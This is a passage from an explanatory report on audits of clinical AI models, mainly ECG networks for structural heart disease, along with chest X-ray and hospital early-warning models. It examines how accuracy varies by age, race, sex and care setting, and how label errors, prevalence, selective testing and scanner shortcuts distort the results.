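Poterucha, Jing and colleagues developed the full EchoNext model on more than a million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from over 230,000 patients at eight hospitals, and described it in *Detecting structural heart disease from electrocardiograms using AI* (*Nature*, July 2025). Its AUROC was 0.852 at those hospitals and 0.78 to 0.80 elsewhere. Otabor and colleagues note that it too was less accurate in older patients.

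These results are less independent than they look, because the Boston rows all come from one hospital and Columbia researchers worked on the valve model, the full EchoNext model and the baseline.

The exceptions are the New York rows, where the accuracy of both low ejection fraction models barely changed with age. Both models lost accuracy with age in Boston, so the difference between the cities probably comes from the patients or the labels rather than the models' design. Zhou and colleagues took their Boston labels from discharge notes, and those labels might be less reliable for older people. That can't fully explain the decline, because Otabor and colleagues used echocardiogram measurements and still found one, though for a broader target.

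Otabor and colleagues' figures also show that age differences between patients can raise a model's overall AUROC, which measures how often it ranks a patient with the disease above one without it. The baseline's AUROC for structural heart disease was 0.790 overall, higher than in any of the three age bands (0.773, 0.751 and 0.732). The model uses age as an input, and structural heart disease affected 31.7% of patients under 65 and 69.5% of those aged 80 or over. Age alone would rank a sick 85-year-old above a healthy 40-year-old. The overall figure includes many such pairs, which the age-band figures exclude. The lower accuracy within an age band applies when a doctor is deciding which of several 80-year-olds needs a scan.

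### Race and sex

*Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an early audit by Noseworthy and colleagues, tested whether a model that detects an ejection fraction of 35% or less works equally well across racial and ethnic groups. According to *Artificial Intelligence and ECG*, a later review, the study covered almost 100,000 patients, and AUROC stayed high in White, Asian, Black, Hispanic and Native American patients. Kaur and colleagues describe the model's training population as homogeneous, so the result suggests that what the model learned from one group largely carried over to the others.

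Later audits found similarly small differences by race. At Stanford, AUROC ranged from 0.77 in White patients to 0.79 in Hispanic patients. In Boston, Otabor and colleagues found AUROCs from 0.778 in Hispanic patients to 0.806 in Asian patients. Among their 6,053 Black patients, the AUROC was 0.802 (95% interval 0.791 to 0.812). That interval is narrow enough to rule out a loss as large as the one they found with age.

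White patients had one of the lower figures in both audits. Zhou and colleagues' model in Boston showed a similar pattern, with an AUROC of 86.9% for White patients and almost 90% for both Black and Hispanic patients. One possible reason is that White patients may be older on average at these hospitals. Comparing racial groups within each age band would test this.

Differences by sex are small and change direction from one test to another, so they don't suggest that ECG models are generally worse for one sex. Zhou and colleagues' model had the higher AUROC for women in New York, but in Boston it scored 85.9% for women and 87.2% for men. Columbia's baseline also did better for women in New York and for men in Boston. When Otabor and colleagues tested how well the baseline detected any structural heart disease at the same Boston hospital, it did better for women (0.801 against 0.778).

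### Young Black patients at Stanford

Kaur and colleagues compared racial groups within age bands and found a gap that the similar overall figures did not show. Among patients aged 40 or under, AUROC was 0.69 for Black patients (95% interval 0.64 to 0.75), 0.80 for White patients, 0.81 for Hispanic patients and 0.82 for Asian patients. Heart failure is uncommon at that age, so the younger Black patients had little effect on the overall figure for Black patients.

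Kaur and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to young Black women, whose AUROC was 0.69 (0.62 to 0.77), well below that of other young women. The evidence that young Black men are unaffected is weaker. Racial differences among young men were not significant, but young Black men and young Black women did not differ significantly either. The result for all young Black patients is based on only about 100 cases of heart failure, judging from the width of the interval, so dividing them by sex leaves few to compare.

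One suggested cause is that some healthy Black women have ECG patterns that doctors would consider dangerous in a White patient. Kaur and colleagues give the example of a young Black woman whose T wave (the part of the trace produced as the heart resets between beats) was inverted. The network gave her a high score, but she did not develop heart failure.

Patterns like hers would cause false alarms. The calibration results point to missed cases, since more Black patients developed heart failure than the network predicted, especially among women. A network could make both kinds of mistake, but harmless ECG patterns don't explain the missed cases. (For Black men the paper is inconsistent, describing their risk as underestimated in one place and overestimated in another.)

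Training on equal numbers from four racial groups didn't remove the gap, and neither did training a separate model for each group. Both methods also reduced the amount of training data, as Kaur and colleagues acknowledge, so a lack of data could still have contributed to the gap. Adding race, age and sex as inputs narrowed it, but partly by making predictions worse for the other groups.

Changing the alert threshold helped more. Lowering it from 0.20 to 0.15 for young Black women raised sensitivity by 21 percentage points and the share of alerts that were correct by 3 points. That second increase may partly reflect small numbers, because a lower threshold normally reduces the share of correct alerts. Kaur and colleagues appear to have chosen the thresholds using the same patients they used to measure the gain, which makes it look larger than it would be in new patients.

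### Missed diagnoses on chest X-rays

In the best-known audit of chest X-ray models, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on large public collections. They counted a diagnosis as missed whenever a network labelled a diseased X-ray "no finding". The networks missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Miss rates were even higher in some combined groups, such as Hispanic women.

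Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that differences in the data could produce this pattern even if a network treated everyone alike. Wrong labels are one possible source. Suppose a network catches 90% of diseased X-rays and wrongly flags 10% of clear ones in each of two groups. If one group's labels are all correct, but a fifth of the X-rays labeled diseased in the other group are really clear, the measured miss rate will be 10% in the first group and 26% in the second.

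Differences in case mix can also produce gaps between groups. A network will miss more disease in a group whose X-rays mostly show early, faint signs. If all groups share one threshold, it will also miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms in a group with lower average scores. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found broadly this pattern of more misses and fewer false alarms, and took it as evidence that the networks selectively underdiagnosed the affected groups. Their critics argued that differences in prevalence or case mix could also lower a group's scores.

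Later work supports part of each argument. The label problem is serious, since the radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's study agreed with only about half of the labels they checked. But label errors would create a false gap only if their rate differed between groups, and a collection's overall error rate doesn't show whether it does.

However, the 2024 study of a vision-language model, mentioned in the previous section, found that the model missed disease in disadvantaged groups more often than radiologists did, especially in Black women. If those X-rays were simply harder to read, the radiologists should have struggled too. Yang and colleagues also found evidence that X-ray models use race, sex and age as shortcuts, which could create real gaps. The 2021 miss rates are therefore a good reason to check a model before using it, but they don't establish how much of the gap the networks caused.

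### Models that read hospital records

CHARTwatch is an early-warning system that predicts death or transfer to intensive care on the general medical wards of a large academic hospital. Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) audited it after it was in use. Sensitivity was similar across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood, but specificity was lower in the oldest patients, which means more false alarms. The hospital had no reliable record of race, and the neighbourhood measures are a poor substitute.

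Epic's Deterioration Index, a more widely used early-warning system, did less well in an audit at eight hospitals in the American Midwest. Hundreds of hospitals use it, but Epic, a medical-records company, did not publish its accuracy by age, sex or race. *Validation of a proprietary deterioration index model* (Byrd, 2023) reports that measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity.

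*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit of two models at Stanford, one from Epic and one that Stanford built. Both identify patients who may be near the end of life, so that staff can discuss their wishes for care with them. Because waiting to see who died would have taken too long, the auditors asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one year, or two years in primary care. They took "no" to mean that the model should flag the patient.

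In primary care, the Epic model's sensitivity rose steeply with age. It flagged 1 of the 15 patients in their seventies whose death would not have surprised their doctors, 7 of 18 in their eighties and 13 of 16 in their nineties. A model that gives older people much higher scores can therefore disadvantage younger patients.

The most striking result by ethnicity came from the cancer wards, where the Epic model flagged 27% of all cases but none of the 13 among Hispanic men whose race was recorded as "other". The auditors calculated a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling these 13 records, but because all 13 were misses, the interval runs from 0% to 0%. An exact calculation gives 0% to 25%, just below the overall 27%. Some patients appear more than once in the data, so the 13 cases may come from fewer than 13 men. The auditors also examined many groups, which makes it more likely that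 at least one would show an extreme result by chance. The result isn't strong evidence of a gap, but it justifies a larger test.

The same problem affects the Epic model's result for patients in their fifties on the general wards. The model flagged none of the 11 cases in this group, and the auditors report that its sensitivity was significantly lower there. But the exact confidence interval for 0 of 11 extends to 28%, which is above the overall sensitivity of 20%.

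In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) audited three more models. They tested one, which predicts death in an American intensive care unit, on 3,099 patients. Its AUPRC was 0.62 for White patients and 0.45 for Black patients. Death rates were similar (11% and 9%), and after adjusting for them, the AUPRCs were still 0.57 and 0.40. Roller and colleagues found the gap significant in a one-sided test, but only 24 of the Black patients died, and the interval for their AUPRC runs from 0.23 to 0.63. The gap in AUROC was much smaller, at 0.89 against 0.86.

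Another of the models sorts patients in a German emergency department by urgency. Of the men it put in the most urgent class, 27% belonged there, compared with 16% of the women. This difference is almost entirely due to prevalence, since 1.8% of all the men and 1.0% of all the women belonged in that class. The published figures imply that the model wrongly put about 4% of other patients there in both sexes, and it caught almost the same share of true cases (87% in men and 85% in women). Roller and colleagues also describe a very strong drop in performance in patients over 85. But for the most urgent class, the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 4% in these patients, and the model caught 14 of their 16 cases.

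The gap for children is harder to dismiss. In the second most urgent triage class, the model caught 40% of children's cases, compared with 53% of cases overall. Wrong labels may explain part of the gap, because staff tend to rate children as more urgent than they are. A manual check found that about 30% of all the triage labels were wrong, so the model may have been right in some of the apparent misses.

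The third model predicts the failure of a transplanted kidney within 360 days. AUPRC was 0.61 for men and 0.49 for women, although failure was slightly more common in the women's records. Roller and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be the blood test usually used to estimate kidney function, which measures creatinine, a waste product from muscle. The test is less reliable in frail people with little muscle, so the model may have poorer information about them. The 43,945 test records came from only 297 patients, so the difference between men and women is less certain than it would be if each record came from a different patient.

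### Are age gaps really more consistent?

ECG models were less accurate in older patients, except in the New York results. The accuracy of PRISM, the multimodal system described earlier, also fell with patients' age. Outside ECGs, the effect of age varies. Rafferty and Rajan's X-ray network had its lowest AUROC in patients under 40 in two collections and in patients over 65 in the third.

Sample size partly explains the apparent consistency. Hospitals treat many older people, so even a modest age gap is easy to detect. At Stanford, Black patients made up 4.0% of the total, and Kaur and colleagues left out Native Hawaiian and American Indian patients because there were too few, so a real gap in those groups would have been missed. The large Boston and Stanford samples show that overall differences between Black and White patients are small for those two ECG models, but they provide little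 evidence about smaller groups or about combinations of race with age and sex.

Other kinds of model can also have consistent race gaps. All eight of Pigot and colleagues' transplant models performed worse for Black recipients. *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging* examined a network that outlines the heart's chambers on MRI scans and found bias almost entirely by race, with only small differences by sex. The bias remained after adjustment for cardiovascular risk factors and other possible explanations.

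Some models also performed worse for patients with missing demographic information. In Boston, Zhou and colleagues' model had its lowest AUROC by race, 81.3%, in patients of unknown race. The Deterioration Index performed poorly for patients who had not disclosed their ethnicity, and Roller and colleagues' triage model caught fewer cases in every urgency class when age was missing. Otabor and colleagues found no such drop for unknown race. Missing details may indicate that a patient arrived in an emergency, so the pattern may partly reflect care setting, which is discussed in the next section.

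### Harder cases, smaller samples or unequal labels?

The best explanation for the age gap in ECG models is that older patients are harder to classify. Scarce training data is unlikely to be the cause at Stanford, because the training set contained more older patients than younger ones, and more of the older patients developed heart failure. Training a separate model for each age band didn't help. Kaur and colleagues found that the scores of patients who developed heart failure overlapped more with the scores of those who didn't as age increased. They think the most likely reason is that disease changes a young person's ECG more obviously. Many older people without heart failure also have abnormal ECGs.

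Otabor and colleagues likewise suggest case mix, but their calibration results indicate that it isn't the whole explanation. They report a calibration slope, which shows whether differences in score match differences in risk. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the scores are too extreme. If older patients only resembled each other more, the slope would stay the same. But it falls from 0.91 in patients under 65 to 0.84 in those aged 65 to 79 and 0.79 in the oldest, so the features the model uses also seem to be weaker evidence of disease in older people.

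Small samples matter more for race, both in training and in testing. The strongest evidence for a training effect comes from comparing the MRI study with earlier work by the same group, in which a model trained on a racially balanced dataset showed much less bias. That dataset was much smaller, however, and the model was less accurate overall. In testing, small numbers make several of the most dramatic results unreliable, including those based on 13 cases among Hispanic men and 24 deaths among Black patients.

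Unequal labels could affect almost any of these audits. In the end-of-life audit, two oncologists supplied every label for the cancer patients. Both could see the Stanford model's alerts, and one sometimes checked them before answering. The question they answered is also an unreliable way to predict death. In earlier studies, answers to it identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who later died.

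Doctors at Stanford may miss more heart failure in Black patients and in women. Kaur and colleagues argue that this would make the true gap larger than the one they measured. That is correct for calibration, because missed diagnoses lower the recorded rate of disease, and the network's predictions for Black women were already below that rate. It isn't necessarily correct for AUROC, because missed diagnoses put sick patients with high scores into the "healthy" group, which lowers AUROC even if the network ranks everyone correctly. Missed diagnoses therefore cast more doubt on the AUROC of 0.69 than on the finding that the network underestimates Black women's risk.

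| Audit | What the model predicts or detects | Tested on | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | Heart failure within five years, from an ECG | 160,312 Stanford patients | AUROC | Falls with age; similar by race overall; low in young Black patients |
| Noseworthy and colleagues | Ejection fraction of 35% or less, from an ECG | Almost 100,000 patients | AUROC | High in all five racial and ethnic groups |
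| Poterucha and colleagues | Structural heart disease, from an ECG | Patients at eight New York hospitals and other centres | AUROC | Falls with age |
| Otabor and colleagues | Structural heart disease, from an ECG | 45,878 Boston patients | AUROC, calibration slope | Both fall with age; small differences by race and sex |
| Zhou and colleagues | Low ejection fraction, from an ECG | 5,442 New York and 16,017 Boston patients | AUROC | Steady with age in New York; falls in Boston |
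| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues | Disease on chest X-rays | Large public collections | Missed diagnoses | More in women, Black, Hispanic, young and Medicaid patients; cause disputed |
| Colacci and colleagues | Death or transfer to intensive care | General medical wards at one hospital | Sensitivity, specificity | Similar sensitivity; lower specificity in the oldest |
| Byrd | Deterioration in hospital | Eight Midwestern hospitals | Bias measures | Worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and for undisclosed ethnicity |
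| *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* | Patients near the end of life (Epic model) | 338 primary care, 150 cancer and 305 general ward records | Sensitivity | Rises with age in primary care; possible gap for some Hispanic men |
| Roller and colleagues | Death in intensive care | 3,099 patients | AUPRC | Lower for Black than White patients, from 24 deaths |
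| Roller and colleagues | Urgency in an emergency department | 9,001 cases | Precision, sensitivity | Lower sensitivity for urgent cases in children; the gap in precision by sex reflects prevalence |
| Roller and colleagues | Kidney transplant failure | 297 patients | AUPRC | Lower for women and older patients |

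## Why does the same model perform differently in a clinic, an emergency department and a ward?

Columbia's public baseline model ranks outpatients more accurately than patients on a hospital ward. Zhou and colleagues give these results for low ejection fraction in the New York test set:

| Care setting | Patients | Low ejection fraction | AUROC, baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic | 1,059 | 6.6% | 87.3% (82.0–91.5) |
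| Emergency department | 1,971 | 15.7% | 86.0% (83.6–88.2) |
| Ward | 2,203 | 24.4% | 81.9% (79.7–84.0) |
| Procedure | 209 | 21.5% | 79.5% (71.6–85.9) |

Only about 70 of the outpatients have the condition, so the clinic's interval is wide and overlaps the ward's. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the clinic's lead over the ward between 0 and 10 points. The evidence of a lead is stronger for the emergency department, which scores between about 1 and 7 points higher than the ward.

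Care settings differ in how common and severe a disease is, who gets the test that confirms it, and what equipment and routines staff use. Each of these differences can change a model's results.

### Prevalence changes what an alert means

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 80% in every setting. With the New York prevalences, its alerts would work out like this:

| Per 1,000 patients | Clinic | Emergency department | Ward |
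|---|---|---|---|
| Have low ejection fraction | 66 | 157 | 244 |
| Correct alerts | 53 | 126 | 195 |
| False alerts | 187 | 169 | 151 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 22% | 43% | 56% |
| Share of unflagged patients who have the condition | 1.7% | 4.4% | 7.5% |

An alert is right 56% of the time on the ward but only about 20% of the time in the clinic, even though the model's error rates are the same in both. To match the ward figure in the clinic without missing more cases, the model would need a specificity of about 96%. The absence of an alert is more reliable in the clinic, where a patient without one is much less likely to have a weak heart than on the ward (last row).

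A hospital that extended the model from its wards to its clinics would therefore see far more unnecessary scans per case found, even if the model were working properly. But prevalence has no direct effect on AUROC, so it can't explain the drop from 87.3% to 81.9%.

### How ill are the patients, with and without the disease?

The case mix also differs between settings, among patients both with and without the disease. Ward patients with low ejection fraction probably have weaker hearts on average than clinic patients with the same diagnosis, which should make their condition easier to detect. But ward patients with a normal ejection fraction are often ill in other ways, which makes low ejection fraction harder to rule out. In New York, AUROC is lower on the ward, so the second effect may be larger.

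An experiment on cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle, shows how large both effects can be. In *Impact of Case and Control Selection on Training AI Screening*, Vrudhula, Stern and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained the same kind of network on ECGs from one Los Angeles hospital, changing only which patients counted as cases and which served as the comparison group. They tested each version on a matched test set, built by the same rules as its training set, and on a population cohort of every ECG from a tenth of the hospital's patients. In their summary, AUROC ranges from 0.660 to 0.898 in the matched test sets and from 0.467 to 0.880 in the population cohort. The ranges in their full table are slightly wider, at 0.650 to 0.898 and 0.426 to 0.898.

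The same table appears in the journal version, *Impact of Case and Control Selection on Training Artificial Intelligence Screening* (Vrudhula, Stern and colleagues, 2024). These are five of the versions:

| Cases in training | Comparison patients in training | Matched test set | Population, cases by diagnosis code | Population, cases from specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any amyloidosis code | Everyone else | 0.705 | 0.702 | 0.844 |
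| Amyloidosis clinic | Everyone else | 0.880 | 0.720 | 0.880 |
| Any amyloidosis code | Thickened heart muscle | 0.660 | 0.570 | 0.690 |
| Any amyloidosis code | Heart failure | 0.650 | 0.517 | 0.545 |
| Any amyloidosis code | Heart failure with weak pumping | 0.767 | 0.467 | 0.426 |

The version in the bottom row did better than the one in the top row on its matched test set, but worse than guessing in the population. A developer who saw only the matched results would have picked the wrong model. The bottom version probably failed in the population because it learned to treat signs of a weak heart as evidence against amyloidosis. Most people who have an ECG have neither condition, and in this version the absence of a weak heart would count as evidence for amyloidosis.

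The last two columns use the same network and comparison patients and differ only in their cases, which isolates the effect of severity. AUROC was 0.116 higher on average when the cases came from the specialist clinic, and Vrudhula and colleagues attribute this to later and more obvious disease. The clinic list had 168 patients and the test set holds a tenth of the hospital's patients, so those cases' ECGs probably came from fewer than 20 people. The highest population figures also come from the specialist-clinic cases. When any patient with a diagnosis code counted as a case, no version scored above 0.733. That figure is more relevant to screening, which aims to find people before a specialist would recognise the disease.

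However, difficult patients don't fully explain the New York ward result. Zhou and colleagues' model scored 87.8% in the emergency department and 86.1% on the ward, a drop of 1.7 points, compared with 4.1 for the baseline. Both models used the same patients and labels. Because the new model separated the ward patients better, some of the baseline's trouble on the ward must come from the baseline itself.

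### The Boston validation

A much larger test found a smaller gap in the same direction. In September 2026, Otabor and colleagues reported results for EchoNext-Mini, the baseline model that Columbia released, on 45,878 patients in Boston. Its AUROC for any structural heart disease was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on the New York test set.

| Care setting, Boston | Patients | Structural heart disease | AUROC (95% interval) | Calibration slope |
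|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 11,195 | 36.9% | 0.796 (0.787–0.805) | 0.99 |
| Emergency or acute | 13,191 | 44.4% | 0.785 (0.778–0.793) | 0.93 |
| Ward or intensive care | 21,492 | 54.3% | 0.773 (0.767–0.780) | 0.90 |

The two-point gap between clinic and ward is too large to be due to chance, but it is about half the gap between the youngest and oldest patients in the same study. The calibration slope is also lower on the ward. Age could explain some of these differences if ward patients are older. Comparing settings within each age band would show how much.

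Otabor and colleagues had to infer where each patient was, because the Boston database has no table of outpatient visits. They compared the time of each ECG with records of intensive care stays, emergency visits and hospital admissions. They counted an ECG as outpatient if it fell outside all of these, unless it was taken on the day of an emergency, urgent or observation admission, or the day before, in which case they counted it as acute. Random mistakes in this sorting would make the settings look more alike, so the true gap may be somewhat larger than two points.

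This comparison can't be checked against Zhou and colleagues' Boston results. They grouped the Boston patients by type of admission, such as urgent, elective or same-day surgery, so there is no outpatient group comparable to the one in New York.

### Blank fields counted as healthy

Staff who write up an echocardiogram may leave a field blank when they see nothing wrong. Otabor and colleagues counted a blank as healthy, as EchoNext's developers had. The developers had tested this rule by checking 50 patient charts for each condition and found at most one mistake in each set, but staff at the developers' hospitals almost always filled in the fields.

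In Boston, by contrast, only 11.5% of the scans had an entry for the severity of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Using other measurements from the same scans, Otabor and colleagues found 278 cases among 40,606 patients whom the rule would have counted as healthy. That is less than 1% of those patients, but roughly one in eight of all aortic stenosis cases in the study.

Most scans had no entry for a leaking aortic valve or for fluid around the heart. The AUROC for the leaking valve was 0.730 with blanks counted as healthy and 0.634 in the scans that had an entry. The first figure is probably too high, because it includes many ungraded patients who are counted as healthy and whom the model scores low. The second is probably too low, because staff tended to grade the valve when they already had reason to worry about it. Otabor and colleagues treat the two figures as bounds. If ward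 staff leave more blanks than clinic staff, counting blanks as healthy could also produce a difference between settings that has nothing to do with the model.

### Risks that are too high in both cities

The model also gives a separate risk for each condition, and those risks are far too high. The last column shows them after a correction that Otabor and colleagues tested.

| Condition | AUROC, New York | AUROC, Boston | True rate, Boston | Average predicted risk, Boston | After correction |
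|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 0.820 | 0.790 | 47.2% | 44.4% | 46.1% |
| Low ejection fraction | 0.852 | 0.835 | 16.0% | 39.9% | 21.6% |
| Thickened heart wall | 0.734 | 0.679 | 22.4% | 41.9% | 21.1% |
| Aortic stenosis | 0.859 | 0.783 | 5.1% | 40.4% | 4.6% |
| Leaking mitral valve | 0.806 | 0.806 | 8.8% | 37.4% | 7.9% |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.2% |

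The move to Boston didn't cause the overestimates, since the New York test set shows them too. There, the average predicted risk of fluid around the heart was 40.0% and the true rate was 1.3%. The scores behave roughly as if each condition affected half of all patients. The correction replaces that assumption with the condition's actual frequency in the training data, which anyone can look up in the public release:

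corrected odds = odds from the score × odds in the training data

The odds for a probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). Low ejection fraction appears in 23.4% of the training recordings, which gives odds of 0.31. A score of 0.40 has odds of 0.67. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.20, or a risk of 17%.

A hospital can apply this correction without its own echocardiograms, and the AUROC stays the same. The correction works less well where the local rate of a condition differs from the rate in the training data. In Boston, the corrected risk of fluid around the heart is still more than three times the true rate. The same problem may arise within one hospital, because a correction based on a mix of patients may not suit both a clinic where 6.6% have low ejection fraction and a ward where 24.4% do.

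### Only patients sent for a scan have labels

Every patient in the New York and Boston data had an echocardiogram because a doctor ordered one. In Boston, the median gap between the ECG and the scan was two days, so many of the ECGs were probably part of the same investigation as the scan. Other tests of ECG models are also limited to patients who had the scan. *Prediction of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Lee and Jung, 2026), for example, tested a different model on emergency patients who had an echocardiogram within 30 days.

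The restriction probably matters most in the clinic. More than a third of the labelled outpatients in Boston had structural heart disease, so they can't be typical of people who have an ECG at an outpatient visit. If the true rate of low ejection fraction among all clinic patients were 2% rather than 6.6%, only about 8% of alerts would be correct at the error rates used earlier.

It also makes the model look more useful for allocating scans. When Otabor and colleagues selected the 10% of patients with the highest scores, 90.1% of them had structural heart disease. But nearly half of all the patients had it, and the study compared the model with scanning patients in random order. Doctors already send the most worrying cases for scans first, so the real gain would be smaller, as Otabor and colleagues acknowledge.

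Selection can do more than inflate the results. It can teach a model a rule that is backwards for everyone else. Suppose a disease leaves no trace on the ECG and affects 10% of patients, whether their ECG is normal or abnormal. Doctors order the confirming test for 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG. They order it for patients with a normal ECG only if a blood test or the symptoms look worrying, which is true of 90% of those with the disease and 10% of those without. For 1,000 patients of each kind:

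| ECG | Tested | Tested patients with the disease | Not tested | Untested patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 180 | 90 (50%) | 820 | 10 (1.2%) |
| Abnormal | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |

A model trained on the tested patients will learn that a normal ECG means a higher risk, although among the untested patients it means a lower risk.

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) worked out this mechanism and looked for it in patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Doctors confirm the syndrome by catheterisation, threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG networks on catheterised patients from an American emergency department to predict who would receive a stent or bypass operation within 10 days. AUROC was between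 0.740 and 0.770 in catheterised patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 in 42,671 patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. In that untested group, patients with higher scores tended to do better.

The two sets of figures measure different things. Nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries, so Schubert and colleagues counted deaths and other major cardiac events within 30 days. Some of those events had causes other than blocked arteries. Doctors may also avoid catheterising very frail patients, who are more likely to die, which could explain part of the reversal without the mechanism in the table.

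A further experiment makes the mechanism more plausible. Schubert and colleagues trained a separate network for each form of the syndrome on a Chinese dataset, then tested them on the same untested Americans. The networks for three types of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709, so the ECG does carry information about who will have a cardiac event. The network for unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, had an AUROC of 0.310. Cardiac events occurred in 34.3% of patients in its lowest-scoring tenth and 5.7% of those in its highest-scoring tenth. A network for all the forms together, with unstable angina making up about 70% of its training cases, had an AUROC of 0.517, close to guessing. However, one of the three types of heart attack whose networks transferred well can also leave the ECG normal, which fits the explanation less neatly.

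One remedy is to give more weight in training to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, this failed with weights based only on the model's inputs but worked once the weights also used information that had influenced the doctors' decisions and was missing from those inputs. A hospital database may not contain that information.

A complete reversal seems unlikely for low ejection fraction, because it usually shows on the ECG. The combined label for structural heart disease is at greater risk of one, because it mixes conditions that the ECG shows well with ones it shows poorly, such as a slightly thickened wall. The full EchoNext model's high hit rate among patients without a previous scan, described earlier, is somewhat reassuring, though doctors had also chosen which of those patients to scan.

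### Equipment, and the place as a clue

A model can be less accurate when different equipment produces recordings unlike those it was trained on. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models trained on 12-lead hospital ECGs were used to identify heart rhythms from single-lead devices. Average AUROC ranged from 41.3% to 80.8% on a handheld device and from 48.1% to 70.4% on a wearable patch. The devices also differed from hospital machines in electrode position, hardware and noise, so the test doesn't show which difference reduced performance.

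Equipment can also make a model look better than it is. If the sickest patients go to one machine, a network can learn to recognise the machine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections reached 0.931 on the two together, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within the NIH and 0.815 at a third site, in Indiana.

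To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of the same size. The sets had the same overall rate of pneumonia and differed only in how the cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, both hospitals together | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
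| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more accurately a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on patients from those two hospitals. At Indiana, it did best after training on the most balanced set, but the collection there had only 39 cases, so its figures are imprecise.

The same thing can happen between departments of one hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error in 6,254 images. Zech and colleagues looked at the images and found that the two departments used machines from different makers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), but here the department alone would have been little help in predicting it, with an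 AUROC of only about 0.51, because nearly all the portable X-rays came from wards.

A network's ability to recognise a place doesn't show that its diagnoses depend on the place. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a study of brain scans, runs the same recognition test on an untrained network and on the raw image to avoid reading too much into such results.

Removing the clue is a more direct test. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network that detected fractures on hip X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. They then chose test patients without fractures who resembled those with fractures. Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUROC (0.76), but matching on weight, pain and recent falls as well lowered it to 0.67. Also matching on hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether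 the doctor had marked the order as urgent, lowered it to 0.52, no better than guessing.

The failure isn't inevitable. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the exercise with another group's hip fracture network, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. However, they had fewer variables for matching those patients, so some clues may have remained.

Testing at a new hospital doesn't always expose this kind of shortcut. Hospitals in many places use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could pass a test at all of them by treating a portable X-ray as a sign of pneumonia, yet be of little help to a doctor who already knows the patient is too ill to move.

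*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to settle the question with public data. It examined a network trained on X-rays and their written reports. In a Spanish collection, an enlarged heart was about equally common on two makes of scanner, so the scanner offered no shortcut, and AUROC was similar on both (0.917 and 0.893). A collapsed lung was over seven times as common on one make as on the other in the training data, and AUROC was 0.875 overall but only 0.801 and 0.852 within the two makes. A scanner shortcut would produce an overall figure higher than both separate figures, and Zech and colleagues' pooled result had the same pattern. But the test set has only four collapsed lungs from one of the scanners, so this result justifies further investigation but doesn't establish that the network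 used a shortcut.

Pedersen and colleagues also tested the chest drain shortcut described earlier and found a gap of only 0.028 between X-rays with and without a drain. Labelling errors may have obscured the gap. They looked closely at five X-rays of patients without a collapsed lung, and three showed an unlabelled drain.

In the New York ECG data, a model that ranked patients by care setting alone, with ward patients at the top and outpatients at the bottom, would have an AUROC of about 0.62 for low ejection fraction. A network might pick up the setting from the machine's filters or from signs of acute illness, such as a fast heart rate. Comparing patients only with others in the same setting removes that advantage. The baseline still scores between 79.5% and 87.3% within the four settings, against 85.2% overall, so most of its accuracy does not come from the care setting.

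## How can a coexisting disease be ruled out as the real signal?

An auditor can treat a coexisting disease much like a care setting, by comparing patients who have it only with others who have it. This is harder with diseases than with care settings, because the disease the model is meant to detect may affect the ECG through the coexisting one. Controlling for the coexisting disease can then remove the signal the model is supposed to find.

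### How are the two diseases linked?

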